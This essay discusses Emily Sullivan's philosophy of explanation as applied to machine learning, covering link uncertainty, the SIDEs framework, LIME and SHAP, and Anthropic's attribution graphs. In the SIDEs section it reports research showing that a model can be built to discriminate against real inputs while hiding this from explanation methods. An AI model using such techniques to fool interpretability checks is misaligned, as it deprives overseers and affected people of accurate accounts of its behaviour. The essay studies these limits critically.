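# What Emily Sullivan's philosophy of explanation implies for AI interpretability claims

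## What does Emily Sullivan say is needed to understand something through a machine learning model?

Emily Sullivan is a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh who studies how people gain understanding from machine learning models, computer programs whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data. According to the university's *Emily Sullivan* page, she moved there from the Netherlands in 2025 and leads a European Research Council project that runs until 2030. The project studies machine learning models as a type of toy model, which is a simple, deliberately unrealistic model.

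Most of her examples are deep neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on a set of training examples. A large network has far more weights than anyone could read, and nobody chooses them one by one. This makes the network opaque. A model's opacity is the extent to which people cannot know how it gets from input to output.

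Researchers in explainable AI (xAI) respond with methods that produce an explanation of a trained model's output, usually without changing the model. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that mattered most to its classification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal components and causal steps by which a network produces its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field aims to understand networks "through causal explanations".

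Both groups want to understand the model, while Sullivan asks whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand its target, the thing the model is about, such as a disease or a city. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2022, she argues that the main obstacle is missing evidence about how the model connects to the world, rather than the model's opacity. Many philosophers of science would expect opacity to prevent scientists from understanding the target, because they hold that simple models give more understanding than complex ones and that people must understand a model before they can understand anything with it. Sullivan commits to no particular theory of explanation or understanding, beyond the idea that explaining why something happens helps people understand why.

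### Three questions about a checkerboard

Her worked example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Two types of actor occupy squares on a grid. An actor moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours belong to the other type, and otherwise stays, so every actor is content with 30% of neighbours of its own type. The rule repeats until nobody moves, and by then the grid has separated into blocks. Schelling first ran the model by hand, with two kinds of coin.

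People can ask how the simulation works, and its rule is enough to explain that without reference to any city. They can also ask how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Answering that requires treating the coins as people of different races and the empty squares as vacant houses. The answer is a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen without evidence that it does happen that way. Explaining why an actual city is segregated requires a how-actually explanation, which needs evidence about that city, and the simulation provides no evidence of why real families move.

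Sullivan calls this gap link uncertainty: a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target. It was high when Schelling introduced his model. Tests in the early 1990s lowered it somewhat by providing limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause of segregation. Had the evidence traced all segregation to institutional racism or individual prejudice, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, even with the same coins and rule. The model is still needed alongside the evidence because it shows why a population with those preferences tends to separate. The amount of evidence needed depends on the field, the question and, she adds in later work, what is at stake.

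### How much of the model can stay hidden

Scientists already accept not knowing some details of how their tools work. A programmer can compute a factorial (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by a recursive procedure or an iterative one, and the two run differently inside the computer. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials has no reason to care which one it uses. Sullivan calls a procedure an implementation black box when people know its broad outline but cannot see, or cannot read, its detailed steps. Schelling's model has such boxes too, since it can be written in many programming languages and nobody knows beforehand which coin will move when. Tracing one coin's path would add nothing to the explanation of segregation, because the explanation does not depend on that path.

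Sullivan holds that some high-level knowledge of a model is necessary to understand a phenomenon through it. If all anyone knew of Schelling's model was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, nobody could use it to explain segregation in terms of preferences, because they would not know that preferences were involved. She also grants that a hidden implementation blocks understanding of the model itself. An engineer who needs to track the state of a factorial computation partway through has to know which procedure is running, because only the iterative one allows this. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also need to know the implementation, because they are trying to understand the network itself.

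Sullivan thinks modellers know more about a neural network than its inputs and outputs. They choose the data, the number of layers and the training method, and they test the result on fresh examples. They can also check it indirectly. For example, saliency maps can help them catch and reject a classifier that separates dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. She admits that such maps are approximate and leave many dependencies obscure, but much of her argument depends on her judgement that they are "enough to satisfy our need to know the high level details".

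### Three equally opaque networks

In her main argument, Sullivan compares three networks that she judges to have the same level of black boxing. The networks are from 2016 to 2018, and their accuracy figures are now out of date.

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a model called Deep Patient on the medical records of over 700,000 patients. They analysed its predictions for 76,214 of these patients. The model used records up to 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014 across 78 medical problems, from severe diabetes to schizophrenia. Sullivan reports that it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

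Sullivan argues that Deep Patient lets people understand how it is possible for a single model to predict a range of diseases from past records, but not why a particular patient became ill or why a given indicator is associated with a given disease. She attributes this gap to the state of medical knowledge rather than to the model's opacity. She points to the model's trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of the tests did not distinguish future patients from other people. That suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, a proxy for disease. She would use clinical trials, longitudinal studies or further statistical models to determine which patterns are real.

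The 2017 melanoma classifier takes images of moles, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Before anyone built the network, there was already extensive evidence that the look of a mole is a sign of cancer, and doctors used it to decide on biopsies. A doctor can therefore use the network to explain why a mole needs attention, and may find new visual patterns worth investigating. The training images showed mostly white skin, which makes the model unreliable for people with other skin colors. Sullivan thinks this narrows the population that the model helps us understand, and compares it to the restricted scope of much medical research.

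Wang and Kosinski (2018) built the face-based classifier using photographs of white Americans from dating websites, where users had stated their sexual orientation. Given five photographs of each person, the network could tell which of two people identified as gay with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth determines orientation. But the network picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The study also treated orientation as binary and fixed, and Sullivan cites other research that is evidence against the theory or against the idea that orientation depends on facial features. So although the network was very accurate, it gave no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

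The comparison gives good reason to think that outside evidence matters, but much less reason to think that opacity matters little. Showing that would require comparing networks with equally good evidence and different degrees of opacity, and Sullivan's three networks are equally opaque. The melanoma case is also somewhat weaker than it looks. The model helps explain why a doctor should order a biopsy, which is very different from explaining why the cells became cancerous.

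### Neural networks as toy models

Whether a network represents anything at all has to be settled before its opacity can matter. Sullivan takes up this question in *Do ML models represent their targets?* If a model represents its target by being similar to it, networks do badly, since a long series of computations on lists of numbers is not much like skin. But Schelling's board is not much like a city either, since moving costs nothing there and no institution discriminates. It is a toy model, which is extremely simple and full of idealizations (intentional distortions) but still about something in the world. Sullivan acknowledges that neural networks are complex, but claims that they function as toy models do. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also argues that deep learning models are best seen as highly idealized models.

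Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen to explain how an unrealistic model can represent its target. In his account, a model represents its target if people with the right key can use the model to draw true conclusions about the target. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same facts from both. Similarly, the melanoma network worked on images resized to 299 by 299 pixels and turned into arrays of numbers, and a suitable key corrects for those changes. The key also weakens the conclusion people can draw. Segregation is certain on Schelling's board, but the key supports only the claim that a weak preference for similar neighbours makes a real city susceptible to segregation.

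For a neural network, the mapping probably takes two steps. First, an interpretability method has to turn the weights into features people can understand, such as the image regions that contributed most to the result. Then somebody has to connect those features to the world, for example by moving from "these differences in pigmentation drove the classification" to "such differences may indicate melanoma". Either step can fail. The method may pick out good signs of cancer that the network never used, or features that the network did use but that have no bearing on cancer.

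Sullivan notes that the interpretability method is itself an idealized model, and she leaves open what makes an idealization fail. She also allows that the right key may be unknown, and that opacity may then become a problem. This makes the inside of the network matter more than it did in the earlier paper, where some rough high-level knowledge was enough. On the view of representation she borrows here, people need a method that gets the features right.

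### What the critics would change

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, hold that direct analysis of a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the target. They also divide each of Sullivan's two main ideas in two. First, they distinguish irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ink on a map, from details that matter even if a rough version will do for some purposes, such as the arrangement of the places. Second, they hold that a link between model and target can fail either because the empirical support is missing or because the model and its data misrepresent the target.

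In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan welcomes the distinction between links and gives an example. A network predicted the risk of death from pneumonia very accurately and rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals already had treatment plans for these patients, so the model was about the wrong thing for deciding who needs treatment. She rejects the distinction between kinds of irrelevance because, she argues, a detail is always relevant or irrelevant to a particular target. For example, even the programming language matters to someone who wants to know how a deployed system will behave.

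The critics also proposed that what people understand through a network is the relationships among features in its data, so they should not expect causal explanations from it. Sullivan accepts this for some contexts but finds it too narrow as a general account. Scientists use these relationships to form hypotheses about causes, which outside research has to confirm. This is why she says that most machine learning models give only how-possibly explanations. Accepting the criticism would add a step to her account, which is to check whether the data describe the right target before collecting evidence for a link. Her reply also states her position more cautiously than the original paper did. She says it is still an open question which aspects of a model's workings people need to know in order to reduce link uncertainty in a given case.

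Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart had already argued, in response to her, that people need to know a lot more than they do. They agree that outside evidence is necessary, but deny that a network is like a factorial function, because nobody can write down the rule for recognizing a handwritten digit the way anybody can for factorials. Even a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels allows 2^784 possible images (about 10^236), and people have labelled a tiny fraction of them. Räz and Beisbart also think saliency maps don't provide the missing knowledge. Each map covers only one input and its close surroundings, and some widely used saliency methods have failed basic tests of whether their output depends on the trained model and its data.

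If scientists do not know which features a network relies on, or why it does well on new cases, they cannot rule out that it succeeds through spurious correlations, so they have no how-actually explanation. Räz and Beisbart deny that this is just link uncertainty, because how a network combines features is a fact about the network. They add that ignorance about the network and link uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated, because people who reduce one usually reduce the other. This seems right, and the two-step mapping gives it some support. They also object that the question "how is it possible to predict schizophrenia?" is about prediction, not schizophrenia. If they are right, Sullivan's tolerance of opacity holds for a weaker kind of understanding, knowing which things tend to occur together, but not for explanations of why things happen.

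Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, later added that link uncertainty could be low and still leave people without an explanation. There might be excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the target, while nobody knows whether it contains anything that would count as an explanation. He discusses a network, trained on the orbits of the planets, from which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had built Newton's second and third laws into it beforehand, a case of "explanation in, explanation out". (Beisbart also writes that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations. She does, and says that Deep Patient cannot give them.)

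Sara Pernille Jensen disputes the toy-model comparison. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that machine learning models are phenomenological models. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) describes such models as using correlations in observed data to make predictions, without mechanistic explanations. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make the same comparison and find that people build machine learning models with little regard to the theory of the field they apply them in. Jensen holds that the models already have an empirical grounding, and that understanding is limited instead by "mechanism uncertainty", which is ignorance of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the model has found.

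Schelling had a mechanism and hardly any data, whereas the makers of Deep Patient had 700,000 patients and no mechanism. Sullivan could answer that link uncertainty already covers this difference, because she asks for evidence connecting the dependencies in the model to those in the target. Her suggestion of clinical trials fits Jensen's diagnosis as well as her own. Adopting Jensen's view might therefore hardly change the advice to medical researchers, but it would change how much credit a network gets before they do that research. Sullivan would say that the network offers a possible explanation, while Jensen would say that it offers a well-supported pattern that still needs explaining. Jensen's description looks more accurate for Deep Patient, which identifies no candidate cause of schizophrenia.

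## When can an inaccurate explanation of a model still be a good one?

Sullivan's account depends on some method for identifying which features a network relies on, and the leading methods only approximate this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers that a reason to avoid them wherever a decision can do serious harm. She writes, "Explanations must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. So it must disagree with the black box somewhere, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

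Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a black box's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

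Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that falsehood alone is no fault, because some of the best explanations in science are false.

### The gas law and the nitrogen model

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It assumes that gas particles do not interact, although they do. Physicists can put the interactions back by adding terms to the equation:

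PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

Here B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. At low pressure and high temperature, the extra terms nearly vanish. The false assumption therefore reveals that interactions make almost no difference under those conditions. At high pressure interactions matter, and physicists switch to another law.

Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. The model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later dropped the 5 km limit because it blamed farms disproportionately. Both simplifications made the calculations easier, but the 5 km limit distorted something relevant to the question people were asking.

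The philosopher Michael Strevens's theory of minimalist idealization fits the contrast. On this theory, a modeller keeps the smallest set of difference-makers (factors that affect whether the outcome occurs) and distorts only the rest. Sullivan adopts this as a working hypothesis about the aim of xAI methods, but she doesn't claim that it is the only way to idealize well.

She also separates the question of how a machine learning model distorts something in the world (the model-world question) from the question of how an explanation distorts the machine learning model (the model-model question). An explanation of a lending model may ignore the way income affects debt in real life if the lending model ignores it too.

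### The four phases of SIDEs

SIDEs (Separating Idealization from Deceptive Explanations) is a framework for deciding whether the distortions in an explanation are acceptable. In a hypothetical case that illustrates it, a lender's model rejects anyone with debt above 40,000 and anyone under 25 with an income below 30,000. One applicant is 22, with a debt of 50,000 and an income of 28,000. The lender's explanation is "rejected because of debt".

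In the first phase, researchers ask what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for bugs may only need the model's usual reasons for rejecting people, while an applicant probably wants the actual reason for their own rejection. Next, researchers identify the idealization practice, meaning how they distort the model and how they justify it. Under a minimalist practice, the lender may leave out income and age only if they made no difference to the decision. Sullivan warns against defending a bad method by claiming that it follows a new practice of its own.

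The third phase covers ideals and rules. Ideals are the values behind the practice, here simplicity and isolating the difference-makers, and rules turn those values into tests that a method can pass or fail. Sullivan thinks xAI most needs new work in this phase. The last phase concerns the explanation that users see. Physicists know where the gas law stops working, but most loan applicants don't know where an explanation of a lending model does, so an explanation that passed every technical test could still mislead them. The idealization succeeds only if it meets the standard in each phase and the phases fit together.

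### Three tests on one rejection

Sullivan offers three candidate rules. In the table, b is the black box, e is the explanation model, X is the applicant's full set of features, and Iₑ is the set of features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Rule | In symbols | In words | "Rejected because of debt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | ∀x b(x) = e(x) | The two models give the same output for every input | Fails |
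| Elimination | ∀Y ⊂ Iₑ, b(X − Y) = b(X) | Removing features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged | Passes |
| Prob | ∀x P(rule(x)) > t | Another rule holds with a probability above some threshold t | Passes for map at t = 0.8 |

The lender's model requires a value for every feature, so to apply elimination, someone has to decide what "removing" a feature means. Suppose a neutral applicant is 40 years old, with a debt of 20 and an income of 50. If we give our applicant the neutral income, the neutral age or both, the rejection stands because the debt is still 50.

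The map criterion compares the models across all applicants and allows no exceptions. The explanation model is the rule "reject if debt is above 40". Suppose it wrongly predicts approval for 12 of 100 applicants. It then fails map, but its 88% agreement passes the prob criterion at a threshold of 0.8, though not at 0.9.

All 12 errors concern people under 25 with incomes below 30, because that is the only other way to be rejected. As in the nitrogen model, the distortion is one-sided, which an average agreement rate can't show. The explanation omits age, which the law may forbid the lender to use.

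Elimination also falls short because it shows that the debt was enough for a rejection, but not that the rejection depended on it. This applicant meets both of the lender's conditions for rejection, so paying the debt down to 20 would not reverse the decision. "Rejected because of income and age" would also pass the test, although it shares no feature with the lender's explanation. Sullivan notes that other theories of difference-making would lead to different rules. Under a counterfactual theory, debt alone probably did not make the difference here. An explanation that listed every feature would pass trivially, so the test also needs to require a short list.

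The loan case counts against part of Rudin's argument. The model rejects everyone with a debt above 40, so an explanation of one decision can be accurate without replicating the whole model. But Rudin could answer that the lender's model can be stated in one sentence, so the lender should publish it. She argues that when data consist of meaningful features, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones, and that a three-rule model using age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. Sullivan's defence of idealization does not weaken that argument.

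### How LIME and SHAP do

Sullivan evaluates two methods most closely, LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation's coefficients are the scores.

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each one causes. In the loan case, start from the neutral applicant and count a rejection as 1 and an approval as 0. Adding the debt changes the output from 0 to 1 in four of the six orders, the exceptions being the two in which income and age both come first. Debt therefore scores 2/3, and income and age score 1/6 each. (In practice SHAP averages over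 data instead of using one neutral applicant.)

Sullivan finds that neither method satisfies map. She cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. That might satisfy prob, but she thinks even 0.8 may be too low for an explanation that is supposed to give causes. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, so her evidence on it is indirect. Slack and colleagues had shown in 2020 that an adversary could make both methods hide the most important feature. Both methods query the black box on artificial inputs, so a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs. Other researchers had found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanation. Sullivan concludes that these methods, judged as minimalist idealizations, probably also distort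 features that make a difference.

The manipulation result shows that a dishonest lender can defeat these methods, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail for an honest one. Newer tests give more. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports that deleting the five features SHAP ranked highest flipped 22.5% of predictions, averaged over six models, compared with 17.8% for LIME and 5.2% for randomly chosen features. The rankings therefore carry real information. However, this test deletes the features a method ranks as important, not the unimportant ones that elimination deletes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) comes closer to testing elimination because it includes a sufficiency score, which measures how well the top-ranked words preserve a prediction on their own. LIME and a version of SHAP again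 beat a random ranking, though that is a fairly weak standard.

Results also vary a lot between cases. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each violated a faithfulness test 6% of the time on housing data, but on wine data SHAP violated it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that LIME found features that mattered to a neural network. But for a model built from decision trees, removing the top 3 features shifted predictions by nearly the same amount as removing 82. This variation supports Sullivan's view that researchers would have to check elimination separately for each decision.

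SHAP can fail even without an adversary. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a stricter version of elimination. Under this version, a set of features explains an output if fixing those features guarantees the output whatever values the others take, and if no smaller part of the set would also guarantee it. This doesn't require choosing neutral values.

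One of their examples is a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. If both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its SHAP score is 0. This is because adding it before the second feature raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while adding it afterwards lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The second feature is irrelevant here but scores 1/4. Someone who relied on these scores to remove the first feature would change the output, so elimination fails. The example proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

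SHAP made the opposite error in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), marking some inputs as relevant although all their connections to the network's hidden layer had a weight of zero. Elimination would not catch this error because it only checks the features that an explanation leaves out.

Ordinary data preparation can affect an explanation as much as the explanation method does. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped people's ages into ranges before running SHAP, while keeping the classifier fixed. For one person in a US income dataset, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. A lender could use such grouping to move age down from the top of an explanation without changing the model.

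### A more favourable view, and a possible remedy

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends LIME as an idealized model against the objection that xAI methods give mere rationalizations, because they compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding, since scientific models also work differently from their targets and make imperfect predictions. He argues that LIME shares three useful features with these models: it is simple, it flags what doesn't matter (for instance, by greying out parts of an image), and it focuses on one causal pattern, how small changes to the input affect the output.

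His example of the third feature is a model of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Those assumptions distort factors that do affect evolution, so that biologists can see the long-term benefit of sharing.

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what LIME is meant to do but doesn't test whether it succeeds. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, so they don't disagree much about current tools. They disagree more about what an explanation may leave out. Minimalist idealization allows an explanation to distort only factors that make no difference, while Fleisher also allows it to omit factors that do make a difference but lie outside the pattern of interest. By that standard, the lender could perhaps leave out the rule about young applicants. Whether this is acceptable depends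 on who decides which pattern is of interest, and an applicant who doesn't know about the rule can't ask about it.

Sullivan's remedy is to use several explanations rather than expect one to do everything. In multiple-model idealization, scientists use several models that each capture part of a phenomenon, even if their assumptions conflict. Chemists do this with two incompatible models of bonding. Researchers could similarly combine LIME and SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. In the loan case, SHAP ranks debt first, and a counterfactual explanation would show that lowering the debt reverses the decision only if the applicant also earns more or is older. A combination is also harder to manipulate. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

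Using multiple explanations has considerable drawbacks. Someone has to decide how to weigh explanations that conflict, and Sullivan gives no rule for this. She also cites research in which multiple explanations confused and overloaded users, so the approach may only suit engineers who are auditing a model. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on altered inputs and can miss the same things.

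### Can Sullivan still rely on saliency maps?

In her earlier paper, Sullivan relied on saliency maps for the high-level knowledge of a network that understanding requires. SIDEs groups saliency maps with LIME and SHAP as feature importance methods and finds that such methods are at risk of failure. Rudin adds that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

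The two papers are partly compatible because they address different questions. The earlier one is about whether scientists can understand a disease through a network, and rough knowledge of the network may be enough for that. SIDEs is about whether an explanation gets the network's own decisions right, though it allows that a probabilistic rule may be good enough for debugging. If maps of many wolf pictures highlight the snow, developers have good reason to suspect that the network relies on it, even if some of the maps are wrong, and they can check by testing the network on dogs in snow. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly defends approximate explanations as sources of hypotheses that scientists then test.

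In her reply to Shech and Tamir, Sullivan agrees that people need to know less about how a model works if several interpretability methods pick out the same features. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also argues that greater inductive risk, meaning a greater risk of harm from accepting a wrong conclusion, demands more transparency. A rough map could then be enough to suggest a new visual sign of melanoma for researchers to study, but not enough to decide which patients get a biopsy.

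A reassuring saliency map can't serve as evidence that a network is sound. Developers can reject a network after finding one serious fault, but to rely on it they need reason to think it has no such faults, and a method that can miss the most important feature doesn't provide that. Even in the melanoma case, where the outside evidence is good, doctors need evidence that the network responds to the mole and not to something else in the photograph. Saliency maps can suggest where to look, but to get that evidence developers would have to alter the mole and the background separately and see which change affects the diagnosis.

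## Do mechanistic interpretability findings show that researchers understand a model?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers also test their claims by altering one thing at a time, but they alter parts of the network rather than parts of a photograph. Sullivan tolerates opacity when researchers use a network to understand a disease or a city. Her view does not make this work unnecessary, because the work aims to understand the network itself.

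Sullivan's papers discussed above do not assess mechanistic interpretability in any detail, so applying them to it extends her view. A circuit is a group of connected components in a network that together perform a task. A circuit diagram is itself a model, and its target is the network. Like Schelling's board, it leaves out nearly everything, and its link uncertainty is high until someone shows that the network works as depicted. Researchers are much better placed than Schelling to show this because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they can measure everything inside a network exactly and intervene on it at any point. The evidence so far shows that researchers understand some of the steps by which some models produce some outputs, which is much less than understanding a model.

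### How researchers build an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a good case because their makers report the method's failures in detail. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* and evaluate it mostly on a small 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

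A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other main layers, called MLPs, process each token separately using neurons. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Many features match something people can name, such as Texas.

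Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs. Its training penalizes both prediction errors and the use of many features at once. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest ones.

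The version of the model built with the transcoder is too inaccurate to study directly, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. The local version then matches the original model's output exactly. But it would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

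The attribution graph shows how features affect each other in the local version. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and a connection of 3 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 6. If another feature contributes 2 and an error term contributes 1, "say Austin" receives 9 in total, of which the researchers can explain 8. In one real graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, features accounted for 80% of the influence on a lenient measure and 61% on a stricter one.

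A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### What the interventions show

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

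To test the graph, the researchers changed features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In Sullivan's terms, the graph alone gives a how-possibly explanation of the answer. The swap is good evidence that the Texas step actually happens, so the researchers have a how-actually explanation for that step on that prompt.

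Other interventions are less convincing. When Haiku calculated 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues also usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the change has the largest effect. Some confirmations are trivial, because the procedure holds the early layers at their altered values, which guarantees the predicted effect there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

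In a broader test, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors compounded over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

### Do the distortions spare the difference-makers?

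Minimalist idealization allows a graph to distort only what makes no difference to the output. Whether attribution graphs meet this standard depends on the prompt, mainly because they hold attention patterns fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step ran through attention, which the graph takes as given. This is as if the lender explained a rejection by saying the applicant was on the list of rejected people. The standard interventions also hold attention fixed, so they would not reveal the omission. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

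The graphs also show only active features by default, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about someone, researchers need to know why these features stayed off, and they have to add them to the graph by hand.

Fleisher's looser standard would be easier for the method to meet, since successful graphs isolate one causal pattern, the flow of information once attention is set. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get "satisfying insight" on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so researchers can't assume the method will work on a new prompt.

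### Rival circuits and random networks

More than one explanation can pass every available test. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The two methods use different steps but give the same output for all four possible inputs.

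Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on functions of this kind and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network even under causal tests. Using small networks let the researchers check every candidate, which nobody can do for a language model, but the results don't establish how common the problem is in language models. Finding one circuit that reproduces a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless someone has searched for others.

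*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard works well for descriptions at different levels, as when biologists study both organs and cells. It also fits Sullivan's suggestion of using several models together. Arithmetic may be an example. Other researchers describe addition in language models as a kind of clock calculation, and Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are more and less precise versions of that method. The standard works less well when two proposed circuits differ on which step causes which, because at most one of them predicts every intervention correctly.

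Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite this work as a reason to worry that some features are statistical artifacts, but add that researchers are already proposing solutions to the known problems with these tools. The artifacts probably come from the text itself, which has structure that even a random network passes along. A long list of readable features is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands the network they came from. The result does not discredit the Texas features, because changing them changed the answer in a sensible way.

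In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes studying a model's neurons directly, which would avoid the distortions of a replacement model. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. The new figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it would remove one source of link uncertainty, but researchers would still have to show what the neurons do together.

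### From activity to a label

Calling a feature "Texas" or "deception" is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Beckmann and Queloz describe good evidence for the label "Golden Gate Bridge", which researchers gave to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, which counts against the broader label "famous landmark". When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

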